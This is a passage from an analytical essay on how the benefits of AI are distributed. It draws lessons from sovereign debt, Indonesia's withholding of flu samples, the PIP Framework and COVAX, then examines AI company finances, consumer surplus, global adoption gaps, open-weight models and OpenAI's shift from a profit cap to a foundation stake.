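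A partial penalty can deter a breach quite well if it lasts. In the earlier calculation with δ = 0.9 and d = 20, the enforceable share was 72 if a breach ended the relationship for good. Suppose a breach instead costs the dominant party 53 per cent of the relationship's value each year for ten years. Discounted to today, those losses equal about 3.1 times one year's value, so the condition becomes s ≤ 3.1 × (80 − s), and the enforceable share is about 60.

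The prospect of future borrowing therefore seems to be a large part of why governments repay their debts, as Eaton and Gersovitz thought, though lenders drift away from defaulters more than they impose a total ban. Unlike the embargoes of medieval merchants, this doesn't need a guild to organise it, because a lender that stays away is usually just protecting its own money. The distress specialists, like the embargo-breakers, still deal with those whom others avoid. In Graf von Luckner and Horn's model, a defaulter rebuilds its reputation by borrowing from these specialists and repaying them.

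Courts also play some part in enforcing sovereign debt. In 2009, New York law governed about two thirds of emerging-market government bonds, and some creditors who refused a settlement later won full repayment by invoking a clause that requires equal treatment. A New York judge cannot take money from a foreign treasury but can interfere with payments that pass through New York. There is little sign that shame matters much, since lenders can avoid a defaulter without disapproving of it.

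### Indonesia stops sending flu viruses

Lenders can punish a default by refusing to lend more. Indonesia tried a similar tactic on drug companies and rich governments by withholding virus samples.

By 2006, countries had been sending flu virus samples to laboratories working with the World Health Organization (WHO) for about fifty years. The laboratories tracked how the viruses were changing and passed samples on to vaccine makers free of charge. By then the H5N1 strain of bird flu had hit Indonesia harder than any other country, which made its samples very important, but at the end of 2006 Indonesia stopped sending them.

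Fidler (2008), in *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy*, traces Indonesia's decision to withhold virus samples to an Australian company that had developed a vaccine from a strain Indonesia supplied. WHO also acknowledged that patent applications had been filed on modified samples without the consent of the countries they came from. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave away their viruses and then could not afford the vaccines.

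Indonesia had a plausible legal case for withholding virus samples. The laboratory network rested on habit rather than a treaty, and the health regulations then in force did not cover flu. Indonesia also drew on the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their genetic resources. Fidler finds this argument weak because the convention protects things that countries have cultivated and want to keep, whereas everyone wanted to get rid of this virus. New regulations took effect in June 2007 and required governments to share "public health information". The United States held that this included virus samples. Others could reply that "information" covers facts about a virus but not the virus itself.

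Offers that did not meet Indonesia's main demand failed to end the standoff. In March 2007 the United States and Japan agreed to give six countries, including Indonesia, a total of $18 million towards vaccine factories and a stockpile. In May, WHO's member states passed a resolution calling for prompt sharing of viruses and fair sharing of the benefits. Indonesia resumed some sharing in September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*, but the dispute remained unresolved. The American health secretary, Mike Leavitt, accused Indonesia of holding out for royalties or other payments. According to the Taipei Times (2008), an adviser to Indonesia's health minister answered that the country did not want money but a mechanism to guarantee developing countries access to vaccines.

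Krishnamurthy and Herder (2013), in *Justice in Global Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, credit Indonesia's refusal to share virus samples with starting the talks that led to a new framework in May 2011. The timing supports them. Experts had warned before the dispute that poor countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic, but years of such criticism had not produced an agreement. Fidler thinks Indonesia's use of its control over the samples changed the politics. Moral criticism still helped Indonesia win support. *Towards mutual trust, transparency and equity in virus sharing mechanism* (2008), which sets out the Indonesian position, reports that most developing countries took Indonesia's side.

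The tactic was also dangerous. If H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people in 2007, the missing samples could have delayed a vaccine for everyone, including Indonesians.

Withholding virus samples gives a country leverage only while researchers can't get them elsewhere. During the Zika epidemic of 2016, Brazil's laws on genetic resources made it hard for foreign researchers to obtain samples. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* reports that negotiations over access became pointless once Zika reached Puerto Rico, where US government scientists could easily get the virus.

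### What companies owe under the flu framework

The 2011 agreement, the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, turned Indonesia's demand into a standard contract. A company that wants samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses from the laboratory network has to sign it. WHO's model contract gives makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs six options, of which they must accept at least two:

- donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccine output during a pandemic, as they produce it
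- reserve at least 10 per cent of that output for WHO at affordable prices
- donate an agreed number of antiviral treatments
- reserve an agreed number of antiviral treatments at affordable prices
- license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries on fair terms, including affordable royalties
- license it without royalties, either to those manufacturers or to WHO

Both 10 per cent figures can be negotiated between 5 and 20 per cent. Companies choose their own options, so a vaccine maker could comply without giving anything away, by reserving some output for sale and licensing its technology for a fee. Makers of other products, such as test kits, accept one commitment. Disputes that the parties cannot settle go to binding arbitration, but both sides have to agree on the conditions.

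WHO's *Standard Material Transfer Agreements (SMTA2) and other contracts* lists agreements with 15 makers of vaccines and antivirals, two makers of diagnostics and 76 research institutions. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, the contracts secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production, up to five million courses of antivirals and 250,000 test kits. The PIP Framework has also collected $350 million in industry contributions.

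Eleven per cent is a small share given how many people live in poorer countries, but the companies owe it by contract, and they signed before a pandemic could make vaccine scarce. Indonesia's refusal to share samples led to this binding promise, and access to new samples gives the companies a continuing reason to honour it. Nobody knows whether they will deliver on time, because there has been no flu pandemic since 2011.

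### COVAX had little to withhold

The framework covers only influenza, so it did not apply to Covid-19. Poorer countries also lacked comparable leverage, because vaccine makers could work from the genetic sequence that scientists in China had published in January 2020, without asking any other country for a sample.

WHO, UNICEF, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI led COVAX, a programme designed to pool demand for COVID-19 vaccines from countries at all income levels and supply 92 poorer ones free of charge. By the end of 2020, 190 economies had signed up. But Gavi (2023) admits that COVAX began without cash reserves, which limited its ability to sign early contracts. By the time it had raised enough money, wealthy nations had bought much of the early supply, according to UNICEF's *Joint COVAX statement on supply forecast for 2021 and early 2022* (2021).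 In September 2021, 80 per cent of people in high- and upper-middle-income countries had received a first dose, compared with 20 per cent in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

COVAX aimed to provide 2 billion doses in 2021. By 15 September it had delivered 280.5 million, according to The Conversation (2021), and its organisers had just cut the year's forecast to 1.425 billion. It missed that forecast too, shipping nearly 1 billion by the end of the year, according to a Gavi text that DevelopmentAid republished, and its total was still just short of 2 billion when it closed in December 2023.

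Lack of money was only part of COVAX's problem. Burger and Smout report in *COVAX goal held back by India export restrictions* that the organisers blamed the lower forecast partly on export restrictions on the Serum Institute of India, a major supplier. COVAX had contracts with manufacturers, but a contract with an Indian company did not bind the Indian government. Gavi's *COVAX* (2021) also mentions production problems with the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines, which leverage would not have fixed.

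COVAX still did a lot of good, supplying 74 per cent of all the doses that low-income countries received during the pandemic. Two-dose coverage in the 92 poorer economies reached 57 per cent, against a global average of 67 per cent, and Gavi, which helped run the programme, cites an estimate of at least 2.7 million deaths averted. This is a real achievement for a scheme that depended on donations and appeals to conscience. The flu framework, by comparison, has yet to deliver any pandemic vaccine. But COVAX's large deliveries began only in the third quarter of 2021, when rich countries had already vaccinated most of their people.

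### The pathogen annex to the Pandemic Agreement

Governments have since tried to extend the flu bargain to other diseases. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which would set the terms for sharing pathogens and receiving vaccines, tests and drugs in return.

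The agreement sets a target of 20 per cent of manufacturers' real-time output. Third World Network, an advocacy group that wants stronger obligations, points out that only half of this is a guaranteed donation. Companies would supply the rest at affordable prices, and each company's commitment would depend on its nature and capacity.

Negotiators missed their deadline in May 2026, and WHO's members gave them up to another year. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that a round of talks in September ended without consensus on which pathogens to cover, which laboratories and sequence databases should take part, or how to set up an advisory group. In mid-November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced that members had made progress and reaffirmed their aim of finishing in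 time for the May 2027 assembly. More than six years after Covid-19 began, poorer countries still have no binding claim on vaccines for the next pandemic unless influenza causes it.

Genetic sequences make the bargain harder to enforce, because a company that can build a vaccine from a downloaded sequence may never need a physical sample. When WHO's members revised the flu contract in 2019, the United States insisted that the change did not extend benefit sharing to the use of sequence data. Indonesia and Thailand wanted the data treated the same way as samples, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Strengthens Benefit Sharing System For Pandemic Flu Vaccine Development*. If the American view prevails, then as laboratory methods improve, countries could lose much of the leverage that produced the framework.

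### How far the comparison with AI holds

A country that gives a developer its health records now in return for cheap medical AI later is much like a bank lending to a government. The history of sovereign debt offers the country some hope, because partners who quietly stop dealing with a defaulter can cause it large losses over a decade. But a developer depends less on its partners than a government that must keep borrowing, because it keeps whatever its model learned from old records. This makes it closer to the debtor in Bulow and Rogoff's proof, whose savings make new loans unnecessary. Losses spread over a decade are also a weaker deterrent to a developer that expects to pull far ahead much sooner.

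Indonesia could bargain over its flu samples because the viruses keep changing and old samples cannot replace new ones. A country might have similar leverage over AI if it controls something developers continually need, such as chip-making equipment, but few countries do. If one government withholds its health records, a developer can probably get records of similar patients from another, much as the Americans found Zika samples in Puerto Rico. A group of countries that pooled their records would be harder to replace, and could imitate WHO by offering every developer the same contract.

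Copying an AI model's weights costs almost nothing, whereas every vaccine dose has to be manufactured. A developer that released its weights could reach every country at once, without the queue that left COVAX's recipients waiting, although countries would still need computers to run the model. Copying has a drawback for countries that supply data, because they lose control of a dataset as soon as someone else has a copy, as they do with a virus's genetic sequence.

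A developer that hosts its own model can also cut off access remotely. It could shut down a hospital's AI system the same day the hospital's country began to withhold data. India could stop vaccine exports but could not take back doses already given, and a bank cannot take back money that a government has already spent. Indonesia was able to hold out in 2007 partly because it was getting so little from the arrangement it left. A country that wanted to follow its example would be wise to have downloaded weights and its own computers, or a second supplier, before threatening to withhold data.

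## Measurements of who gains from AI so far

The chip designer Nvidia earns far more from AI than the best-known model developers do. Its revenue for the three months to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its net profit. The table compares these results with those of Anthropic and OpenAI for July to September, which Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

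| Company | Revenue in the quarter | Profit or loss | Per $100 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion net profit | $56 profit |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | $0.6 billion operating loss | $3 loss |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion adjusted operating loss | $109 loss |

The developers' figures are not fully comparable. Anthropic published its figures in a filing for its stock market listing, while OpenAI's loss comes from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw. Anthropic counts all sales made through its cloud partners, but OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales, so part of Anthropic's lead comes from different accounting. OpenAI's loss is an adjusted figure, and on Anthropic's own adjusted measure, Anthropic made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue.

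Ishtiaque (2026), in *OpenAI Cuts $150 Billion Valuation as Anthropic Reports $80 Billion Loss*, gives a far larger loss for Anthropic, $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. This net loss was about five times the company's revenue for the period. Because the operating loss in the following quarter was small, the net loss probably reflects changes in the value of financial instruments more than the cost of running models.

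### Where the money goes

OpenAI spent roughly $2.09 for every dollar it earned, and its investors and lenders had to cover the difference. Some of that money goes to chip suppliers. In the same quarter, Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks, slightly more than the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. So the people funding AI developers are currently subsidising users and enriching Nvidia's shareholders.

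At that rate, Nvidia would make about $260 billion a year, or roughly 0.2 per cent of world output of about $120 trillion. This is above the Windfall Clause's threshold for payments. If Nvidia had signed the clause, it would owe 1 per cent of the $140 billion above the threshold, or $1.4 billion. But if only model developers had signed, the clause would collect nothing, because the extraordinary profits have so far gone to Nvidia, which sells to them.

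Investors expect the developers to gain later. In late November they valued Anthropic, by then a listed company, at about $1.2 trillion and OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026). These valuations are guesses about future profits and could be badly wrong. OpenAI had already cut its proposed valuation by $150 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales had not grown for two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below internal projections.

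The two developers have also made large commitments to buy computing power, which Parekh puts at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Together, these equal more than twelve years of the developers' combined revenue at its late-November pace. The commitments may be easy to meet if revenue keeps growing fast. Otherwise, the developers will have a strong reason to raise prices or cut back on free services, and customers who built their work around today's prices will have to pay more or switch.

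### What users gain

*Consumer surplus* is the value that buyers get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for money. Each of the 1,908 people in the March 2026 survey received one offer, picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The shares of people who refused each amount form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value of a month's access.

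That average was $124.50. Multiplying it by 115 million users and twelve months gives a surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, but the value per user had fallen slightly.

The typical user gains much less than the average. Half of the users in the March survey would have given up chatbots for about $11 a month. According to an earlier estimate in slides by Collis, 42 per cent of users in 2024 would have refused $20 to give up AI for a month, 28 per cent would have refused $55, and 12 per cent $400. Joining the seven points he lists with straight lines gives an average of $98 per user. The 28 per cent who would have refused $55 account for about $92 of that, or roughly 94 per cent of the measured benefit.

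About half of the $98 also comes from the part of the curve between $150 and $400, where a few more acceptances would change the total a lot. People may not do what they say they would, so their answers can't be trusted completely. On the other hand, the true average could be higher, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues capped every valuation at $500 in 2026 and 12 per cent of respondents turned down even that amount.

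Another difficulty is that people usually want more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the first amount is the right one to use for something people already have. That is reasonable for measuring welfare, but it means developers could not collect the $172 billion by charging more.

### Whether users get nearly everything

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson comparing a consumer surplus of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion in American revenue for the leading developers. Collis concluded that consumers received about 93 per cent of the welfare gains, or $97 billion of the combined $104 billion. If this is right, the market already passes most of the gains on to consumers.

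However, the calculation subtracts what users pay from their gains but doesn't subtract companies' costs from their revenue. If it counted profit instead, OpenAI's share in 2026 would be negative. It also leaves out Nvidia, which sells to developers and cloud companies, and what businesses gain from the AI they buy.

The revenue figures are also already out of date. The 2026 paper compares its American surplus with a forecast for 2025 of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $108 billion. Much of this comes from businesses and from outside the United States, so it cannot simply replace the older figure, but users' share of the gains is harder to judge than the 93 per cent implies.

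Brynjolfsson and colleagues support their view with an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that innovators captured only about 3 per cent of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. If Nvidia's yearly profit of $260 billion were 3 per cent of AI's total benefit, that benefit would be about $8.7 trillion a year, around fifty times the measured surplus of American consumers. Gains to businesses and to people abroad could fill some of that gap, but probably not all. It seems more likely that suppliers are keeping well over 3 per cent for now, and that their customers are paying for benefits they hope to see later. Nordhaus's figure describes returns over decades, so it may still prove right for AI once competitors catch up.

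The survey suggests why individual users do fairly well. They had used an average of 2.6 AI products each, and neither the number of products nor the choice between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude significantly affected how much they valued AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean the tools are close substitutes for the average user. The survey question was about losing every chatbot at once, but someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini the same day and lose very little. A developer that treats ordinary users badly can therefore expect them to leave, though a hospital that has built its records system around one model cannot switch so easily.

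### Time saved at work

About half of the users in the March survey used AI for work. Respondents said it supported 20 per cent of their work on average, with a median of 10 per cent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite an estimate that AI supports between 1 and 7 per cent of work hours, or 24 minutes to nearly three hours of a 40-hour week. These figures measure how much people use AI at work, and the time they save could be more or less.

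Randomised trials can measure how much time AI saves on particular tasks. Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that such evidence now covers customer support, software development, legal analysis and writing. A developer's own examples are less reliable, but they show that large time savings can reach poor countries. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The office now produces its outbreak report in under an hour instead of up to a day.

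Who benefits when AI saves time depends on the job. A self-employed translator who finishes early can stop work or take on another client. An employee who finishes early often gets more work, so the employer gains unless pay rises too. Employees can also gain if making their work cheaper increases demand for it. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that US employment of software developers rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025 to a record 2.2 million, while AI coding tools were spreading fast. Microsoft, which sells one of those tools, says it is too early to know their full effect on jobs. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that AI had already made programmers replaceable by then.

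### Falling prices, and costs for people who don't use AI

The price of a given amount of AI work has fallen fast. *Measuring the AI Economy*, a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, reports estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by over 140 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000 per cent a year. These figures imply that the price fell by about 89 per cent a year, because buyers spent about 2.4 times as much each year and got about 21 times as much.

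Most of that fall came from better software. Computing capacity grew by about 200 per cent a year, so the price of a unit of capacity fell by only about 20 per cent. The output estimate is also partly circular as evidence about prices, because its quality adjustment is based on the fall in API prices for models of the same ability.

A year of price declines at this rate would make AI much more affordable for poor users. In Ethiopia, moderate API use that cost 17 per cent of monthly output per person in early 2025 would cost about 2 per cent. But an Ethiopian company that competes with foreign ones may need the best model, whose price may not fall at all.

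AI can also make other things more expensive. Data centres compete with phone makers for memory chips and with households on the same grid for electricity. Consumer surplus leaves out these effects. The median American user values chatbots at about $11 a month, so an $11 increase in monthly phone and electricity costs would cancel the benefit. People who don't use AI would be worse off. They are the great majority of adults in poorer countries, where a rise in the price of the cheapest phones could also keep some people offline and therefore without AI.

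### Which countries use AI

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products, then adjusts for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. The adjustment probably matters most where people go online mainly by phone, so the estimates for poor countries are likely the least certain. Microsoft combines the country estimates into figures for a richer "Global North" and a poorer "Global South". The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's latest update.

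| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft stresses that the gap is widening. It reported that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North as in the South in the first quarter of 2026, which is true in percentage points. The proportional increases were closer, at 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. Over the whole period in the table, the North's rate has stayed at about one and three quarter times the South's, so poorer countries are neither catching up nor falling much further behind in relative terms. At its recent pace, the South would reach the North's early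 2025 level around late 2028, more than three years later.

Lack of internet access explains a good part of the difference. About 90 per cent of people in the North are online, compared with 66 per cent in the South. Dividing AI use by internet access gives a rough rate of AI use among people online of 31 per cent in the North and 23 per cent in the South. If the South had the North's internet access and its new users took up AI at the same 23 per cent rate, nearly half of the gap would close. This estimate is probably optimistic, because people who are still offline tend to be poorer and have less schooling.

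Some countries are well below the averages. In Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, the gap widens sharply in countries with output below $20,000 per person, and some of the poorest countries have adoption rates below 10 per cent. Nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. Language also affects adoption. Even after allowing for income and internet access, rates are lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where models have had little text in local languages to learn from.

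Developers can fix the language problem, and have done so where it is profitable. In South Korea, adoption rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, and ChatGPT use surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. But South Korea is a rich country with many potential subscribers. Similar work on Chichewa, the main language of Malawi, would bring a developer far less revenue.

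Counting users also treats someone who asks one question a month the same as someone who works with AI all day. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) found that, among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some used three times as much of ChatGPT's advanced reasoning per person as others. Income alone did not explain the difference. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this finding, since the page also announces programmes to help governments adopt its products, but the finding illustrates how equal adoption rates could hide very unequal benefits.

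### Computing power and models that anyone can download

Computing power is far more concentrated than use. The United States and China share 86 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity, according to Microsoft research reported by the Russian site ИноСМИ in *"Разрыв особенно велик": в отчете Microsoft об ИИ вскрылось неприятное* (2026). Other countries have to share the rest or rent machines from abroad. Data-centre capacity is only a rough guide to power over AI, because ordinary web servers are little use for training a model.

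Open-weight models give weaker parties some protection from this concentration. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek publish the weights of capable models, which limits what other developers can charge, even for customers who never download the weights. Suppose the best hosted model would be worth 100 a year to a hospital, while an open model would be worth 80 and cost 20 to run. The hospital would gain 60 from the open model, so the hosted model's developer cannot charge more than 40. If the open model improves until it is worth 95, that limit falls to 25.

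An open model therefore improves the hospital's outside option, but leaves it dependent on whoever supplies its computers. A country that rents all its computing power from American companies could download a Chinese model and still lose access to it if the American government told those companies to stop serving that country. The publisher of an open model can also keep its next version private, so open models protect users only while somebody keeps releasing good ones or the old ones stay good enough.

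### Models that developers hold back

Restricted release works in the opposite direction. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models, and Parekh notes that people inside the companies also have far more computing power than everyone else. A developer might use such a model only in its own research, or offer it to a few partners first.

Withholding a model can hurt a customer that never expected to use it. The hospital in the example still gets 60 from its open model whatever anyone else has, but a software company's income depends on what its rivals can do. If a rival gets early access to a model that halves the cost of writing software, the company's open model may no longer bring in any business. Its outside option would then be worse even though its own technology had not changed. The same could happen to a country whose exports compete with those of a favoured country.

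Anthropic reports that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious security flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. A model that can do this would also be useful to attackers, which is a serious reason to hold it back and give defenders access first. Everyone who uses the repaired software becomes safer, including many people without access to the model.

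But someone has to decide who counts as a defender. If the developer gives priority to large technology companies and its home government, they will protect the systems they care about most, and a hospital in Malawi that runs unusual or outdated software may have to wait. Malawi's government also has few ways to object, because it was never able to buy the service and so can't threaten to stop buying it.

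### Do markets share the gains unaided?

The measurements give considerable support to the view, which Dennis and colleagues took seriously, that markets can spread the use of AI. Adoption rose in almost every economy in the second quarter of 2026. Prices have fallen steeply, and many people pay nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American users with higher incomes valued AI only slightly more than those with lower incomes, and that a college degree made no significant difference to how much users valued it.

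The word "unaided" is harder to defend. AI companies reach customers over power grids and phone networks that governments often built or subsidised, and they depend on schools to teach people to read. Where these are missing, cheaper models do little. Dennis and colleagues observe that software spreads more easily than physical technologies, but that people need computers and reliable connections to run it. Adan and colleagues warn that AI's present course risks excluding billions of people from its benefits. About 84 per cent of working-age people in the Global South do not yet use AI, so the warning is fair for the short run. Public spending on electricity and internet access would probably help most of them more than a lower price for ChatGPT.

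Ownership of AI developers is much less widely shared than use of their products. If everyone on Earth held an equal stake in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose combined valuation is about $2.45 trillion, each person's share would be worth roughly $300. That is more than two years of chatbot use is worth to the median American user, and it is a much larger sum relative to income in Malawi than in the United States. Anyone with a brokerage account and some savings can now buy shares in Anthropic, which is some improvement on private ownership, but most people have neither.

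Control over AI is distributed differently from its use. The United States is home to several of the leading developers and much of the world's computing power, yet only 33.0 per cent of its working-age population used AI in the second quarter of 2026, ranking it 21st in the world. Singapore's rate was 64.3 per cent. Singapore's residents probably get more out of AI per head, but American companies and officials have far more say over which models exist and who may use them.

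## What became of developers' promises to share

Unequal ownership of AI developers would matter less if the owners had bound themselves to give the largest profits away. OpenAI adopted such a rule in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. The company was still losing money, so nobody had received anything under the rule.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Willison traced how its mission statement changed across its tax filings and quotes the 2016 version, in which OpenAI wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible".

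OpenAI's 2018 charter promised less. It no longer mentioned an even distribution, and nobody could work out from it what they were owed. OpenAI did promise to use any influence it gained over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid concentrating power unduly. It said its primary fiduciary duty, a duty to put someone else's interests first, was to humanity. It also promised that if a safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

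By 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, which donors were unlikely to provide. OpenAI (2019) announced a new "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a limit agreed in advance with each of them, and everything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. The limit for the first investors was 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower limits in later rounds.

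An investor who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion. If the investment earned $400 million, the investor kept all of it, and if it earned $3 billion, the nonprofit got $2 billion. The nonprofit effectively received 100 per cent of returns above the limit, compared with a top rate of 50 per cent in the Windfall Clause's sample schedule.

With limits this high, the nonprofit would receive money only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful. OpenAI said it expected this, predicting that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed to investors and staff. To guard against self-dealing, only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake, and only members without one could vote on payouts and other decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. But OpenAI warned in the announcement that it might change the arrangement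 "as the world changes".

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then prompted OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in charge.

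OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. All of them own ordinary shares, with no limit on what they can earn. The foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

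Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft. Microsoft therefore earns money from OpenAI as a supplier as well as an owner, even if OpenAI never makes a profit, while the foundation has no supplier income.

Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A foundation committee can stop a model's release. The agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025) also requires public reports at least once a year, and 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement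 alone.

None of these conditions specifies how much the foundation has to give away, when, or to whom. The clause closest to benefit sharing requires the company to give the foundation free access to whatever models, research and staff time it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree, the foundation's board decides. It is unclear whether this would cover free service for hospitals in poor countries, but a foundation that wanted to provide it could cite the contract.

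A lot depends on whether the foundation would ever oppose the company. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try to assert itself in November 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and he was back within a week. This supports Weissman's conclusion, if not quite his reason for it, because it shows that a board with full legal control can still have less power than its employees.

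At closing, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, and the conditions required only one of the seven to leave the company's board within a year. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which the foundation's board may choose to give up.

### What the public lost and gained

Critics can fairly say that the public lost its claim to nearly all of any extreme profits. Defenders can reply that the foundation gave up a claim that might never have paid out and got a very large stake that it can start to spend. Who is right depends on how rich OpenAI becomes.

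Suppose the limits for all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion. This is a made-up figure, and the table ignores the warrant and any later share issues.

| Total value OpenAI pays out | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 0 | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
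| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The shares are worth more than the old claim as long as the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. If there is a 10 per cent chance of the $20 trillion outcome and a 90 per cent chance of the $1 trillion one, the old claim under the cap would be worth $1.9 trillion on average, and the shares about $0.75 trillion. On these numbers, the foundation gave up more than half of the expected value of its claim.

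That assumes OpenAI would have honoured the cap. If there was only a 40 per cent chance that a company about to owe $19 trillion would pay, the two claims are worth about the same. Shares are probably more reliable. Under the cap, every dollar above the limit would have gone to the nonprofit instead of investors, so all the investors had a reason to fight it. As a holder of ordinary shares, the foundation gets dividends when other shareholders do, and managers would find it hard to cheat the foundation without also cheating Microsoft.

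The foundation can also act sooner. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that it now has a path to major resources before AGI arrives. This is the company's own case, but the point is sound, because under the cap the nonprofit had to wait for investors to collect up to 100 times their money. The foundation's first commitment is $25 billion for health research and protecting society against AI's risks.

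The warrant would restore some of the foundation's lost claim if OpenAI's share price rose more than tenfold, and the foundation would receive more shares the further the price rose beyond that. A tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same. OpenAI describes the extra equity only as "significant", so it is impossible to say how much of the lost claim it would restore.

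OpenAI's directors approved the terms unanimously after taking independent financial advice, and Delaware hired its own adviser. But a fair price for the old claim depends on the chance of extreme success, which no adviser can know. If OpenAI still believed its 2019 prediction, it bought back the public's claim cheaply, but if it had come to expect only very large profits, the foundation got a good deal. The cap also protected against one company's owners taking a large part of the world economy. A 26 per cent stake gives much weaker protection against that, though it may suit a charity with work to do this decade.

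### Who changed OpenAI's plans

Investors were the main reason for the change. OpenAI says the new structure lets it raise capital and attract staff. Microsoft's consent mattered too. In September, Taylor (2025) announced in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC* that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion, and referred to a non-binding agreement with Microsoft on the plan.

The effect of public criticism is harder to judge. Built In's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Era Begins. Can It Stay True to Its Mission?* (2025) reports that OpenAI had to change its first plan after a fierce backlash. But the attorneys general were pressing OpenAI during the same months, and both Jennings and Taylor credit talks with them for changes to the plan. The attorneys general could have gone to court, while most critics could only withhold their approval. Criticism probably had most of its effect by giving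 elected officials a reason to use their powers.

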